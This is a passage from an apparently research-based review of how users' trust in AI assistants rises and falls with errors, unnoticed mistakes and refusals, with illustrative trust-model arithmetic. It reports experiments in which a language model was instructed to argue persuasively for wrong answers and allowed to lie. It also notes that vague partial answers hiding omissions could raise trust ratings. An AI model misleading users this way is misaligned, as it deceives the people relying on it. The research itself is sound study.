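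Trust was highest in the group that had three good sessions. Among the groups with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. People whose only good session came first trusted the adviser more, on average, than people whose only good session came last (*p* = 0.013), and about as much as people who had a bad session followed by two good ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions matter.

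Part of that advantage may be arithmetic, because Tolmeijer and colleagues compared averages over all three sessions. A good first session raises all three ratings, though by less each time, while a good last session raises only the last. Suppose a user starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and every session counts equally. Good-bad-bad gives ratings of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40, and bad-bad-good gives 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40. The averages are 0.52 and 0.33, although both users end up with the same trust. The same arithmetic predicts a gap between good-good-bad and bad-good-good. The study found no significant gap there, so arithmetic is not the whole explanation, although with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

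Trust fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one, but it could also recover. In the group that had one bad session and then two good ones, trust rose after each good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues had not expected the second rise, and suggested that people may forgive early faults in a system that seems to be learning.

Reliance followed a different course from trust. Participants could open a suggested home and check it against the tenant's conditions. In the group with two bad sessions and then a good one, at most 12% of those who looked at a suggestion submitted it while the adviser was wrong, but 67% and 73% did so in the two searches where it was right. They could still recognise good advice after two bad sessions. However, some people stopped looking. In the group that only got bad advice, the share who asked for a suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to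 29% in the last, so most of them would not have found out if the adviser had then improved.

In a week-long experiment in Vienna, 171 participants prepared for a daily quiz with a study assistant that picked out the important parts of a text. Researchers made the selections by hand. On the fourth day, the assistant gave 82 participants the wrong parts. They rated their trust at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 87 for the rest. The next day, after one correct selection, their average rose to 85 among those who had heard what went wrong and 80 among those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

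Trust fell about as much here as in the running-total illustration, but it recovered faster. In the illustration, a user who starts with 8 and 2 would reach 0.85 after three successes, drop to 0.73 after a failure, and recover only to 0.75 after another success. Perhaps participants saw one bad day after three good ones as a glitch. The researchers had first tried the study over seven weeks, with one quiz a week, but only 13 of 75 people finished. Such dropout helps explain why long experiments are rare, and why the people who complete one may not be typical.

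### Early errors and late errors

Researchers disagree about whether an error does more damage early or late in a series. In Kahr, Rooks and colleagues' *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases, each before and after getting advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early ones. Kahr and colleagues concluded that late errors do less harm because by then a good record has made people more tolerant.

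*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the study, 364 people worked with an image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images. Depending on the group, the classifier wrongly flagged the first image, the last, one at random or none, and any mistake was either severe or mild. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild one in the same place.

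Timing mattered much less than that contrast suggests. Averaged over severe and mild mistakes, trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. The large differences between particular groups appeared only in the military task. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no mistake, the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08). The study had 16 groups of about 23 people each, so its result for late, severe mistakes in a military setting is only suggestive, and there is little evidence that it holds elsewhere.

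A student abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance also reports lower trust after a late error than after an early one, but no difference in how far people followed the advice. The students wondered whether many participants had noticed the errors.

Much of the disagreement could come from when and how the researchers measured trust. In Guo and Yang's model, the order of events changes the path of trust but not its final level, because the model only adds up successes and failures. With the earlier numbers and one failure in ten answers, a failure at the start lowers trust by 13 points, from 0.80 to 0.67, and trust then climbs to 0.81. If the failure comes last, trust climbs to 0.89 and then drops by 9 points, again to 0.81. Early errors will therefore look worse to a researcher who measures the drop, but not to one who measures trust only at the end.

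To explain why late errors sometimes look worse at the end, the model needs the further assumption that people gradually forget. Suppose that both totals shrink by 3% before each new answer. The same user's trust then drops 14 points after an early failure and 11 after a late one, but ends at 0.82 if the failure came first and at 0.80 if it came last. These numbers are invented and the final gap is small, but they show that Kahr and colleagues and Freel and colleagues could both be right. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the last image, so people who saw an early mistake had since watched the classifier get 13 images right.

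The task may matter too. A false alarm about a security risk could get someone killed, as one of Freel and colleagues' participants pointed out, and one such case may outweigh a good average. Feedback also matters, because an error affects trust only if the user notices it. How much people rely on a system also differs from how much they say they trust it. Kahr and colleagues found that timing affected reliance, but the Berlin students found that it affected only trust.

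The question is partly artificial for someone using an assistant at home, because there is no last image. Every error is the latest one when it happens and becomes an early one if the user carries on. The laboratory results suggest that an error will reduce trust most just after it happens, and that good answers will then gradually restore it, unless the error was bad enough to make the user stop using the assistant.

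### Several errors in a row

Errors may also damage trust more when they occur in a row. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave people an automated aid for recognising CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots. In some groups, the aid made several consecutive errors near the beginning, middle or end. These groups trusted it less overall than a group without such a run, although its average reliability was the same, and a run near the end left trust significantly lower than no run did. Wang and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end.

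People may also have good reason to lose trust after several errors in a row. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of each other, it has only about a one in twelve chance of making three in a row somewhere in 100 answers. A run of errors is therefore a reasonable sign that something has broken or that the assistant is weak on the subject. Someone who asks six questions about an obscure pension rule and gets four wrong answers should stop asking it about pensions, whatever its overall record, but those errors are no reason to distrust its spelling. Wang and colleagues used an aid that did a single kind of task, so their experiment cannot show whether people limit their distrust to the subject where the errors occurred.

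### When the assistant gets better

Companies often replace the models behind their assistants, so a user's experience from last spring may be with a system that no longer exists. Guo and Yang's trust model assumes constant reliability, and unless older answers lose weight, it adjusts to such changes too slowly. Suppose, with the same invented weights, that someone has had 1,000 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and an update then cuts this to 70%. After another 100 answers, trust will have fallen only from 0.82 to 0.79, although the level that matches 70% reliability is 0.54. If the totals shrink by 3% with each answer, trust will already be close to 0.55. Giving recent events more weight is therefore useful when reliability changes, even though it looks like a bias when reliability is constant.

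People notice when a system gets worse, but they can be slow to notice when it improves. In Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues' *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, participants had to identify the dominant colour in an image on each of 300 trials, with an automated recommendation to help them. Trust declined in the group whose recommendations went from 100% reliable to 50%, but it also declined in the group whose recommendations went from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust grew.

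The running-total model fits the group that started at 50% badly. If reliability rose evenly, the model with the earlier weights predicts that a user's trust would drop from 0.80 to about 0.42 after 60 trials and then climb back to about 0.61. But the team reports on the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab's website that trust kept falling to the end, even once the recommendations were always right.

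The team's explanation is that people had learned early on to ignore the recommendations. They got no direct feedback on whether a recommendation was correct, so anyone who had stopped paying attention could not know that the recommendations had improved. This explains why trust failed to rise, but not quite why it kept falling, since a user who learns nothing should keep the same opinion. People may have counted every disagreement as the system's mistake, even at the end, when all the mistakes were their own.

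Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants could check each suggestion against a list of conditions, and their trust did recover after a bad start. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, people were far better at telling good assistants from bad ones when they learned the correct answers. These tasks differ in many ways besides feedback, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but people have to see an improvement before it can restore their trust. People put off by an assistant that was bad at tax for two years may never find out that it has become good at it.

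Trust can lag even when a model visibly improves. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, of which only the third was wrong. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings, and some participants still expressed distrust after the later correct answers. Some lag is expected because each reliability rating was about a new answer, while trust in the model also depends on the earlier ones. The recovery was logarithmic, quick at first and then slower, which is roughly how running totals behave. Still, Martell and colleagues warn that an early error may permanently damage trust, though the 17 correct answers that followed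 may be too few to tell.

### Chatbots over weeks and months

Studies of people using language models in their own work are still short, and the shortest cover a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), the trust of people who wrote with a model's help rose by an average of 0.111 points on a 7-point scale with each exchange. At that pace, nine exchanges would add about a full point. A rise like this could mean that people are adjusting their trust to match the model's reliability, or only that they are getting used to it, and trust ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

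Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot on a code base of about 23,500 lines. The students rated their trust before a lecture introducing the tool, at the end of it and after a 10-day project. Average trust rose throughout, but after the project students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work by hand. They trusted the tool more and had also learned where it fails, as they would if their trust were becoming better calibrated. The study couldn't test this because it didn't compare the ratings with how often Copilot was right.

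The longest recent study with repeated ratings of a chatbot-style assistant lasted eight weeks. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) surveyed employees of North Carolina's Department of Transportation before and after a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts documents, summarises emails and takes meeting notes. They analysed 124 of the 133 people who answered both surveys, excluding nine who had given every item the same rating in at least one survey. Average trust barely changed, from 3.20 to 3.24 on a 5-point scale, while ratings of usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62.

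Individual employees' attitudes changed much more than the average did. Shoghli and colleagues had sorted the employees beforehand into 35 sceptics, 70 cautiously positive users and 19 champions, according to their trust, their intention to use Copilot and how useful and easy they expected it to be. By the end, 40% of the sceptics had become cautiously positive, and 68% of the champions had moved to a less enthusiastic group. Some of this movement could have happened even if using Copilot had changed nobody's mind. People who give extreme answers on one survey tend to give less extreme ones on the next, because some of them were just having an unusually good or bad day the first time. Without a comparison group that never used Copilot, nobody can tell how much of the movement came from experience with it.

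The employees also had weekly training, and their trust score included an item about sensitive data, so the score wasn't only about correct answers. Other field studies have a similar difficulty. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool meant to make chatbot users more aware of risks, and participants rated their trust in chatbots after one week and again after two. Unlike most studies, it included a follow-up survey question about whether the second rating had been about the chatbot itself, using it with the tool, or both.

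Evidence about longer periods comes mainly from users' own accounts. Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Across the studies, people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, which the dissertation notes may not always be appropriate. Tolerance is justified if users have learned that errors are rare or easy to catch, but users who have just got used to the errors trust the system too much.

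### Surveys that ask different people each time

Some apparent trends come from surveys whose respondents change between waves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that ratings of AI's reliability rose over three waves of a survey. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so at least 15 people in the second had not taken part in the first. The ratings may have risen because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

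Suppose 50 users rate their trust in an assistant at 0.8 and another 50 rate it at 0.4, for an average of 0.60. If 30 of the less trusting users give up on the assistant and stop answering surveys about it, the average rises to 0.69, although nobody trusts it more than before. This distortion is a particular danger in research on failures, because the people an assistant has failed most often are the most likely to leave.

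Surveys that question different people each time also can't show whether individuals regain trust. Average trust could hold steady at 0.60 because nobody's trust ever changes, or because a tenth of users lose trust every week while another tenth regain it. To tell these apart, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly and keep track of those who drop out.

A single survey is even weaker evidence of how trust changes. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. Repeated success may have built their trust, or those who already trusted it may have used it more, as the paper acknowledges. Students who knew little about how language models work also trusted ChatGPT more than those who knew a lot. The survey didn't record how often ChatGPT was right for each student, so it can't test whether frequent use alone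 makes trust more accurate.

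## Errors that users do not notice

A cook who gets the wrong oven temperature from an assistant will probably notice when the food is cooked, but a tenant who gets a wrong summary of a 60-page lease may not find out for years. Until then, the tenant will treat the summary as a reason to trust the assistant. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are the most direct test of what happens to reliance when nobody points out the errors.

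### Five conversations with an adviser

In each of the four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, later GPT-5) instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

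In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the adviser disagreed with them, the share who switched to agree with it rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth if the adviser was always right. The share fell from 77% to 54% if the adviser was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same kind of conversations without learning the answers, and their reliance on the three advisers didn't diverge. The table shows the share who switched in the last conversation.

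| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages are lower in Experiment 3 because Jones and colleagues changed the last question. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one the person felt unsure about, which helps explain why 61% followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. In Experiment 3, which had 420 students, it was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, so a difference between two batches of students can't explain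 the result. The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. Students without feedback showed no sign of preferring the bad adviser, but they couldn't tell it from the good one either.

Feedback also had a drawback. Two thirds of the students whose adviser had a perfect record gave up a right answer they had been almost sure of after the adviser gave a wrong one. Their trust matched the adviser's record, but they couldn't tell that this answer was wrong.

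Some students in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint naming an answer instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can learn which source to believe without conversation if they find out the correct answers. Conversation mostly made the advice more persuasive, including the bad advice. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of students by talking to them and 16% by hinting.

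### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI adviser the first time they talked to it came to agree with it. After it had given four right answers, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and rely on the adviser more as its record grew, but they concluded that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. An unplanned comparison, which adjusted for how often the adviser was arguing for the truth, did show a rise, from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably adds some trust. But if people start out trusting an assistant and lose trust only when they see errors, they will keep trusting one whose errors they do not notice, even if its record does not justify that trust.

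Human advisers got less of this initial trust. Experiment 4 used American adults recruited online, some of whom discussed the questions with another participant instead of the AI. In the first conversation, 50% switched to the human adviser's answer when the two disagreed, and 51% did after four right answers. Jones and colleagues suspect that people with the right answer often explained it badly. When arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, and the AI in about 5%. One person defended a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Everyone in this experiment got feedback, so it can't show whether people without feedback catch a human's errors better than an AI's.

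### Doubting the answer but not the assistant

In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, even the students without feedback switched to the always-right adviser's answer more often when it disagreed with them (83% of the time) than to the always-wrong adviser's (53%). Afterwards, they estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale). Yet in the last conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. For an error to lower trust, then, a user has to doubt the answer and also judge the assistant less reliable because of it.

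Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got no feedback reported more trust in advisers who often agreed with them, but not in advisers who were often right. Jones and colleagues controlled for agreement by having the adviser agree with each person in exactly half of the first four conversations. Outside the laboratory, users can always see whether an assistant agrees with them, so one that tends to go along with them may seem more reliable than it is.

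Even users who know that an answer was wrong may not know why. In Experiment 1, students rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. For the always-wrong adviser, their average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, so they thought the two explanations about equally likely, although the adviser had in fact been told to mislead them. If people punish dishonesty more than incompetence, as research on trust violations suggests, they may be too lenient with an assistant that is deliberately misleading them and too harsh with one that has made an honest mistake.

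These experiments exaggerate some of the difficulty. The questions were so hard that people got about half of them right, as they would by guessing. Nobody earned anything for accuracy, and the five conversations took place in one session. Most participants were students at one American university, and everyone who took part without feedback was a student. The adviser was also trying to persuade them and was allowed to lie, whereas an ordinary assistant makes most of its errors by accident and may retract them when challenged.

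People who are sure of a right answer have some protection against false arguments, though those who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that when people were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people were 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point. Unfortunately, people mostly consult an assistant about things they aren't sure of.

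### How many errors people catch

Research on AI advice rarely measures whether people notice errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and from reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies they tabulate measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism. If someone follows a wrong answer, a study that records only the decision can't show whether they missed the error, suspected it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing.

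In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People caught 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the AI had skipped an important step. Participants also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A confident tone made people less likely to find errors without changing how much they said they trusted the system. Moral judgements are an unusual test because readers may disagree about the right answer. People asked to look for an error also probably find more than people using an assistant for everyday tasks.

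Experts miss errors as well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. They readily spotted incorrect or incomplete answers, but appeared to overlook some subtly invented details and faulty citations until they worked through a structured list of error types. A student using the same system to read those papers would be even less likely to notice invented details.

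People do respond to errors that are easy to see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for producing diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Users can check a diagram against what they asked for, but a date or a dosage is much harder to check.

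### Adding missed errors to the model

Guo and Yang's model, with its running totals of good and bad experiences, assumes that users recognise every failure. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it. Suppose that users notice only a share *d* of errors and count the rest as successes. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, noticed errors make up a share *e* = *d*(1 − *p*) of all its answers, and the other 1 − *e* look fine. Let *w* be the weight of a failure divided by the weight of a success (*wf*/*ws*). Trust then settles at

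(1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* + *w*·*e*).

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, its user notices 30% of its errors, and each noticed error counts twice as much as an answer that seems right. Out of 100 answers, 30 are wrong and the user notices 9, so trust settles at 0.91/(0.91 + 0.18) = 0.83. The user would have the same experience, and the same trust, with an assistant that was right 91% of the time if they noticed every error. They cannot tell the two cases apart, even after long use, unless some of the hidden errors come to light.

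| Share of errors noticed | Long-run trust, assistant right 70% of the time | Long-run trust, assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.82 |

To find the point where trust matches reliability, set the formula equal to *p*. Rearranging gives 1 − *p* = *e*(1 + *p*(*w* − 1)), and since *e* is *d*(1 − *p*), dividing both sides by 1 − *p* leaves

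*d* = 1 / (1 + *p*(*w* − 1)).

With *p* = 0.7 and *w* = 2, this is 1/1.7, or about 0.59. A user who notices fewer than 59% of the errors trusts the assistant too much, and one who notices more trusts it too little, because each noticed error counts double. If failures and successes have equal weight, trust is calibrated only when the user notices every error. Overreacting to noticed errors can therefore make up for missing others, but only on average, since a user who notices 59% of errors still accepts about 12 wrong answers out of every 100 answers given.

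Trust also depends on the kind of error. With the detection rates that Park and colleagues found, trust in the 70% assistant would settle at 0.79 if all its errors were omissions and at 0.66 if they were all contradictions. False alarms also lower trust. If users caught 39% of omissions but mistook 15.5% of right answers for errors, trust would settle at 0.63 instead of 0.79. Those users would trust the assistant slightly too little overall while accepting most of its wrong answers.

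### What people report from everyday use

In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of the 187 respondents who used language models said they had noticed fabricated information, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. About half of the respondents said their trust was unchanged. This group may include people who had always expected errors and people who had missed every error.

Some respondents lost trust only when they saw the survey's example of a fabrication. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The assistant was no less reliable than before, but this person had learned that earlier answers which looked fine might have been wrong.

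Users could find hidden errors by checking answers. In response to a question about this, 38% of respondents said they always checked, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. But some who said they always checked also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Others checked only when an answer seemed odd, which doesn't catch errors that look plausible.

In writing, there may be no clear error to notice. In *Authorship Drift*, 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1 and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each exchange. Average trust rose during the session. *Authorship Drift* suggests that this happened because an essay has no single right answer, so people judge replies by their fluency and count each fluent one as a success. In the model's terms, *d* is close to zero and trust drifts towards its maximum.

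However, the researchers classed 76.5% of participants as having stable trust, and found that increases came mainly from people who had begun with less trust. This is partly because they counted only rises of at least two points, so nobody who began at 6 or 7 could qualify. Participants' confidence that they could write the essay alone also fell, by 0.115 points per exchange on the same scale. Jones and colleagues found that less confident people were easier to talk into a wrong answer, so long sessions could make errors harder to catch while trust rises, though neither study tested this.

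### Visible refusals, hidden errors

Users can overlook an error far more easily than a refusal. They also don't see the wrong answer that a refusal may have spared them. They therefore see a cautious assistant's limits every time it declines, but can miss many of a careless assistant's limits because its wrong answers are plausible.

Suppose two assistants get the same 100 questions and each would answer 70 correctly. The careless one answers everything. The cautious one declines 30 questions, of which it would have got 20 wrong and 10 right, so it gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. This means 86% of its answers are right, compared with 70% for the careless assistant. Assume again that users notice 30% of errors and count each error they notice twice as heavily as a success. Trust then depends on how heavily they count a refusal.

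| Weight of a refusal (a success counts 1) | Trust in the cautious assistant | Trust in the careless assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 2, the same as a noticed error | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The careless assistant earns more trust once users count a refusal against an assistant more than about a quarter as heavily as they count a success in its favor. Counting refusals makes sense for a user who wants to know how often an assistant will help, but it is a mistake when deciding whether to believe its answers, because the assistant that refuses more gives more reliable answers.

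There is good evidence that users rate an assistant lower when they can see its errors. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each judged nine answers, six of which contained minor or major fabrications. Some people saw only the answers, some also saw web search results, and some ran a search themselves. Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less accurate and gave the model a lower overall rating, although everyone judged answers from the same pool. People who ran their own searches gave the model this lower rating even though they also rated the true answers as more accurate than the other groups did. A company that gives its users a good way to check answers may therefore get lower ratings than a competitor whose assistant makes just as many errors but is harder to check.

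The evidence that refusals reduce trust is weaker. Nahar and colleagues' later experiment found that refusals satisfied people even less than false answers did. Participants with a stronger need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. That need varies from person to person, so the effect of a refusal probably does too, and a cautious assistant won't always be rated lower than one that risks a false answer.

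Partial compliance avoids the loss of trust that a visible refusal can cause. A vague answer about cleaning products that leaves out the dangerous combination contains an omission, the kind of error that people in Park and colleagues' study missed most often. A developer who replaced refusals with such answers might well see complaints fall and trust ratings rise, even though users knew no more about what not to mix with bleach.

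## How users react to a single refusal

Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance so they could compare it with more open ways of saying no. Their 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each participant put two ready-made questions to each chatbot, producing 3,840 question-and-reply pairs. The questions sounded harmless, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. One question was how to recover deleted messages from a phone, with either a benign motive (helping a relative get back treasured photos and messages) or a malicious one (exposing someone else's private conversations).

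GPT-4o had written five replies to every question beforehand. The examples below are invented, but they follow the definitions in the study.

| Strategy | Example reply to the question about deleted messages |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't help with that, because it could expose somebody's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't go into recovering messages, but I can suggest some guides to backing up a phone." |
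| Partial compliance | "Whether messages can be recovered depends on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed." |
| Full compliance | "Look in the Recently Deleted folder first. If they aren't there, restore a backup from before you deleted them." |

Some participants got full answers when their motive was benign and refusals when it was malicious, and the others got the reverse. All participants rated each reply on ten 7-point scales. Three measured how far the chatbot had complied, how far it should have complied, and whether the reply matched what they expected. The other seven covered helpfulness, ethical appropriateness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration, disturbance and willingness to use the chatbot again.

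### Ratings of the five replies

These are the average ratings that the study's regression gives for each strategy, across both motives:

| Strategy | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
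| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Partial compliance had less than half the harmful effect of a direct refusal on every measure in the table and on disturbance.

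The user's motive hardly mattered on average. The reply's strategy accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while motive accounted for about 0.04%. People preferred full compliance even when playing someone with bad intentions. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched expectations, but this explains less than it seems to, because rating a reply as expected and rating it as satisfying are close to the same judgement, made a few seconds apart.

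Zheng and colleagues' figures mostly suggest that people with a benign motive took refusals worse than people with a malicious one, although the paper concludes the opposite. In the study's design, refusing a benign question was always a mistake by the chatbot and refusing a malicious one was always correct. The regression therefore couldn't separate the effect of the motive from the effect of the mistake, and its individual coefficients mean little. Added together, however, the coefficients give a predicted rating for each combination of motive and response. By these predictions, people with a benign motive were less satisfied than people with a malicious one by 0.66 points after a direct refusal and 0.62 points after an explained refusal, with practically no difference after partial compliance. People seem to resent an open refusal more when they have done nothing wrong.

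The study is mainly evidence about over-refusal, because its questions included how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Almost anybody would be annoyed by a chatbot that declined to answer those. The results can't show how people react when an assistant declines something plainly dangerous. Participants were also only pretending to have malicious motives, and nobody could check how seriously they took the role.

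### Votes and departures

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial in *As an AI language model, I cannot*: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and a "diverting" one. One of their two studies covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests that policy stopped it from fulfilling. Participants found the brief denial significantly more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. The sample was small, about 105 people according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026).

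In both experiments, a bare "no" was the worst option. The results differed for redirection, which Zheng and colleagues' participants liked no better than an explained refusal. Perhaps redirection seemed less generous to them because they also saw full answers and vague but friendly ones.

Both experiments gave people made-up situations, but *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used votes on people's own requests. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see replies from two models side by side and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by type by hand, trained a program to recognise the types (it was right 88% of the time) and ran it on 49,938 comparisons. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morals, and a technical refusal cites something the model lacks, such as live data. Replies with a caveat mention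 such a concern but still attempt the task.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Visitors could see the other model's answer, which must have made a refusal look worse than it would alone. Someone using a single assistant has no second answer to compare the refusal with. It's also unclear how much of the gap between ethical and technical refusals comes from the reason given. The two kinds occur in response to different requests, and when one model can't look up today's gold price, the other may well be unable to either.

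Visitors were a little more forgiving when the request was clearly bad. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the request and 7% when it didn't. The rate reached 15% for requests about illegal activity. But the filter flagged only 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

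Longer ethical refusals also had higher win rates. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, compared with 1.6 points for a similar increase in how closely the reply matched the topic of the request. Pasch suggests that longer refusals seem more considerate because they give reasons or alternatives. Some of the higher win rate may reflect a general preference for long replies, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

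Kireyev studied what users do after a refusal, which preference votes don't show. Language models are partly random, so they sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Whether a particular user is refused is therefore partly luck, and Kireyev compared users who were refused with users who were answered to measure the effect of the refusal itself. The data were public logs of conversations with 15 models, limited to those whose first message showed some sign of risk. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

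Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue. The drop ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, users appeared slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the same request.

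These effects are smaller than one might expect from the ratings. Many people who are annoyed by a refusal continue the conversation, but this isn't a sign of trust, because their next message may be an attempt to get around the refusal. Users can also leave without losing trust. Someone who learns that the assistant won't help with a tax dispute and goes to an accountant has drawn a sensible conclusion.

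### What a refusal implies about the person who asked

Part of the annoyance may come from what a refusal suggests about the user. Li and colleagues analyze this using pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Their central concept is "face", the self-image that a person claims in front of others. A refusal threatens face by getting in the way of what the person wanted to do, and can threaten it further by suggesting that they shouldn't have wanted to do it.

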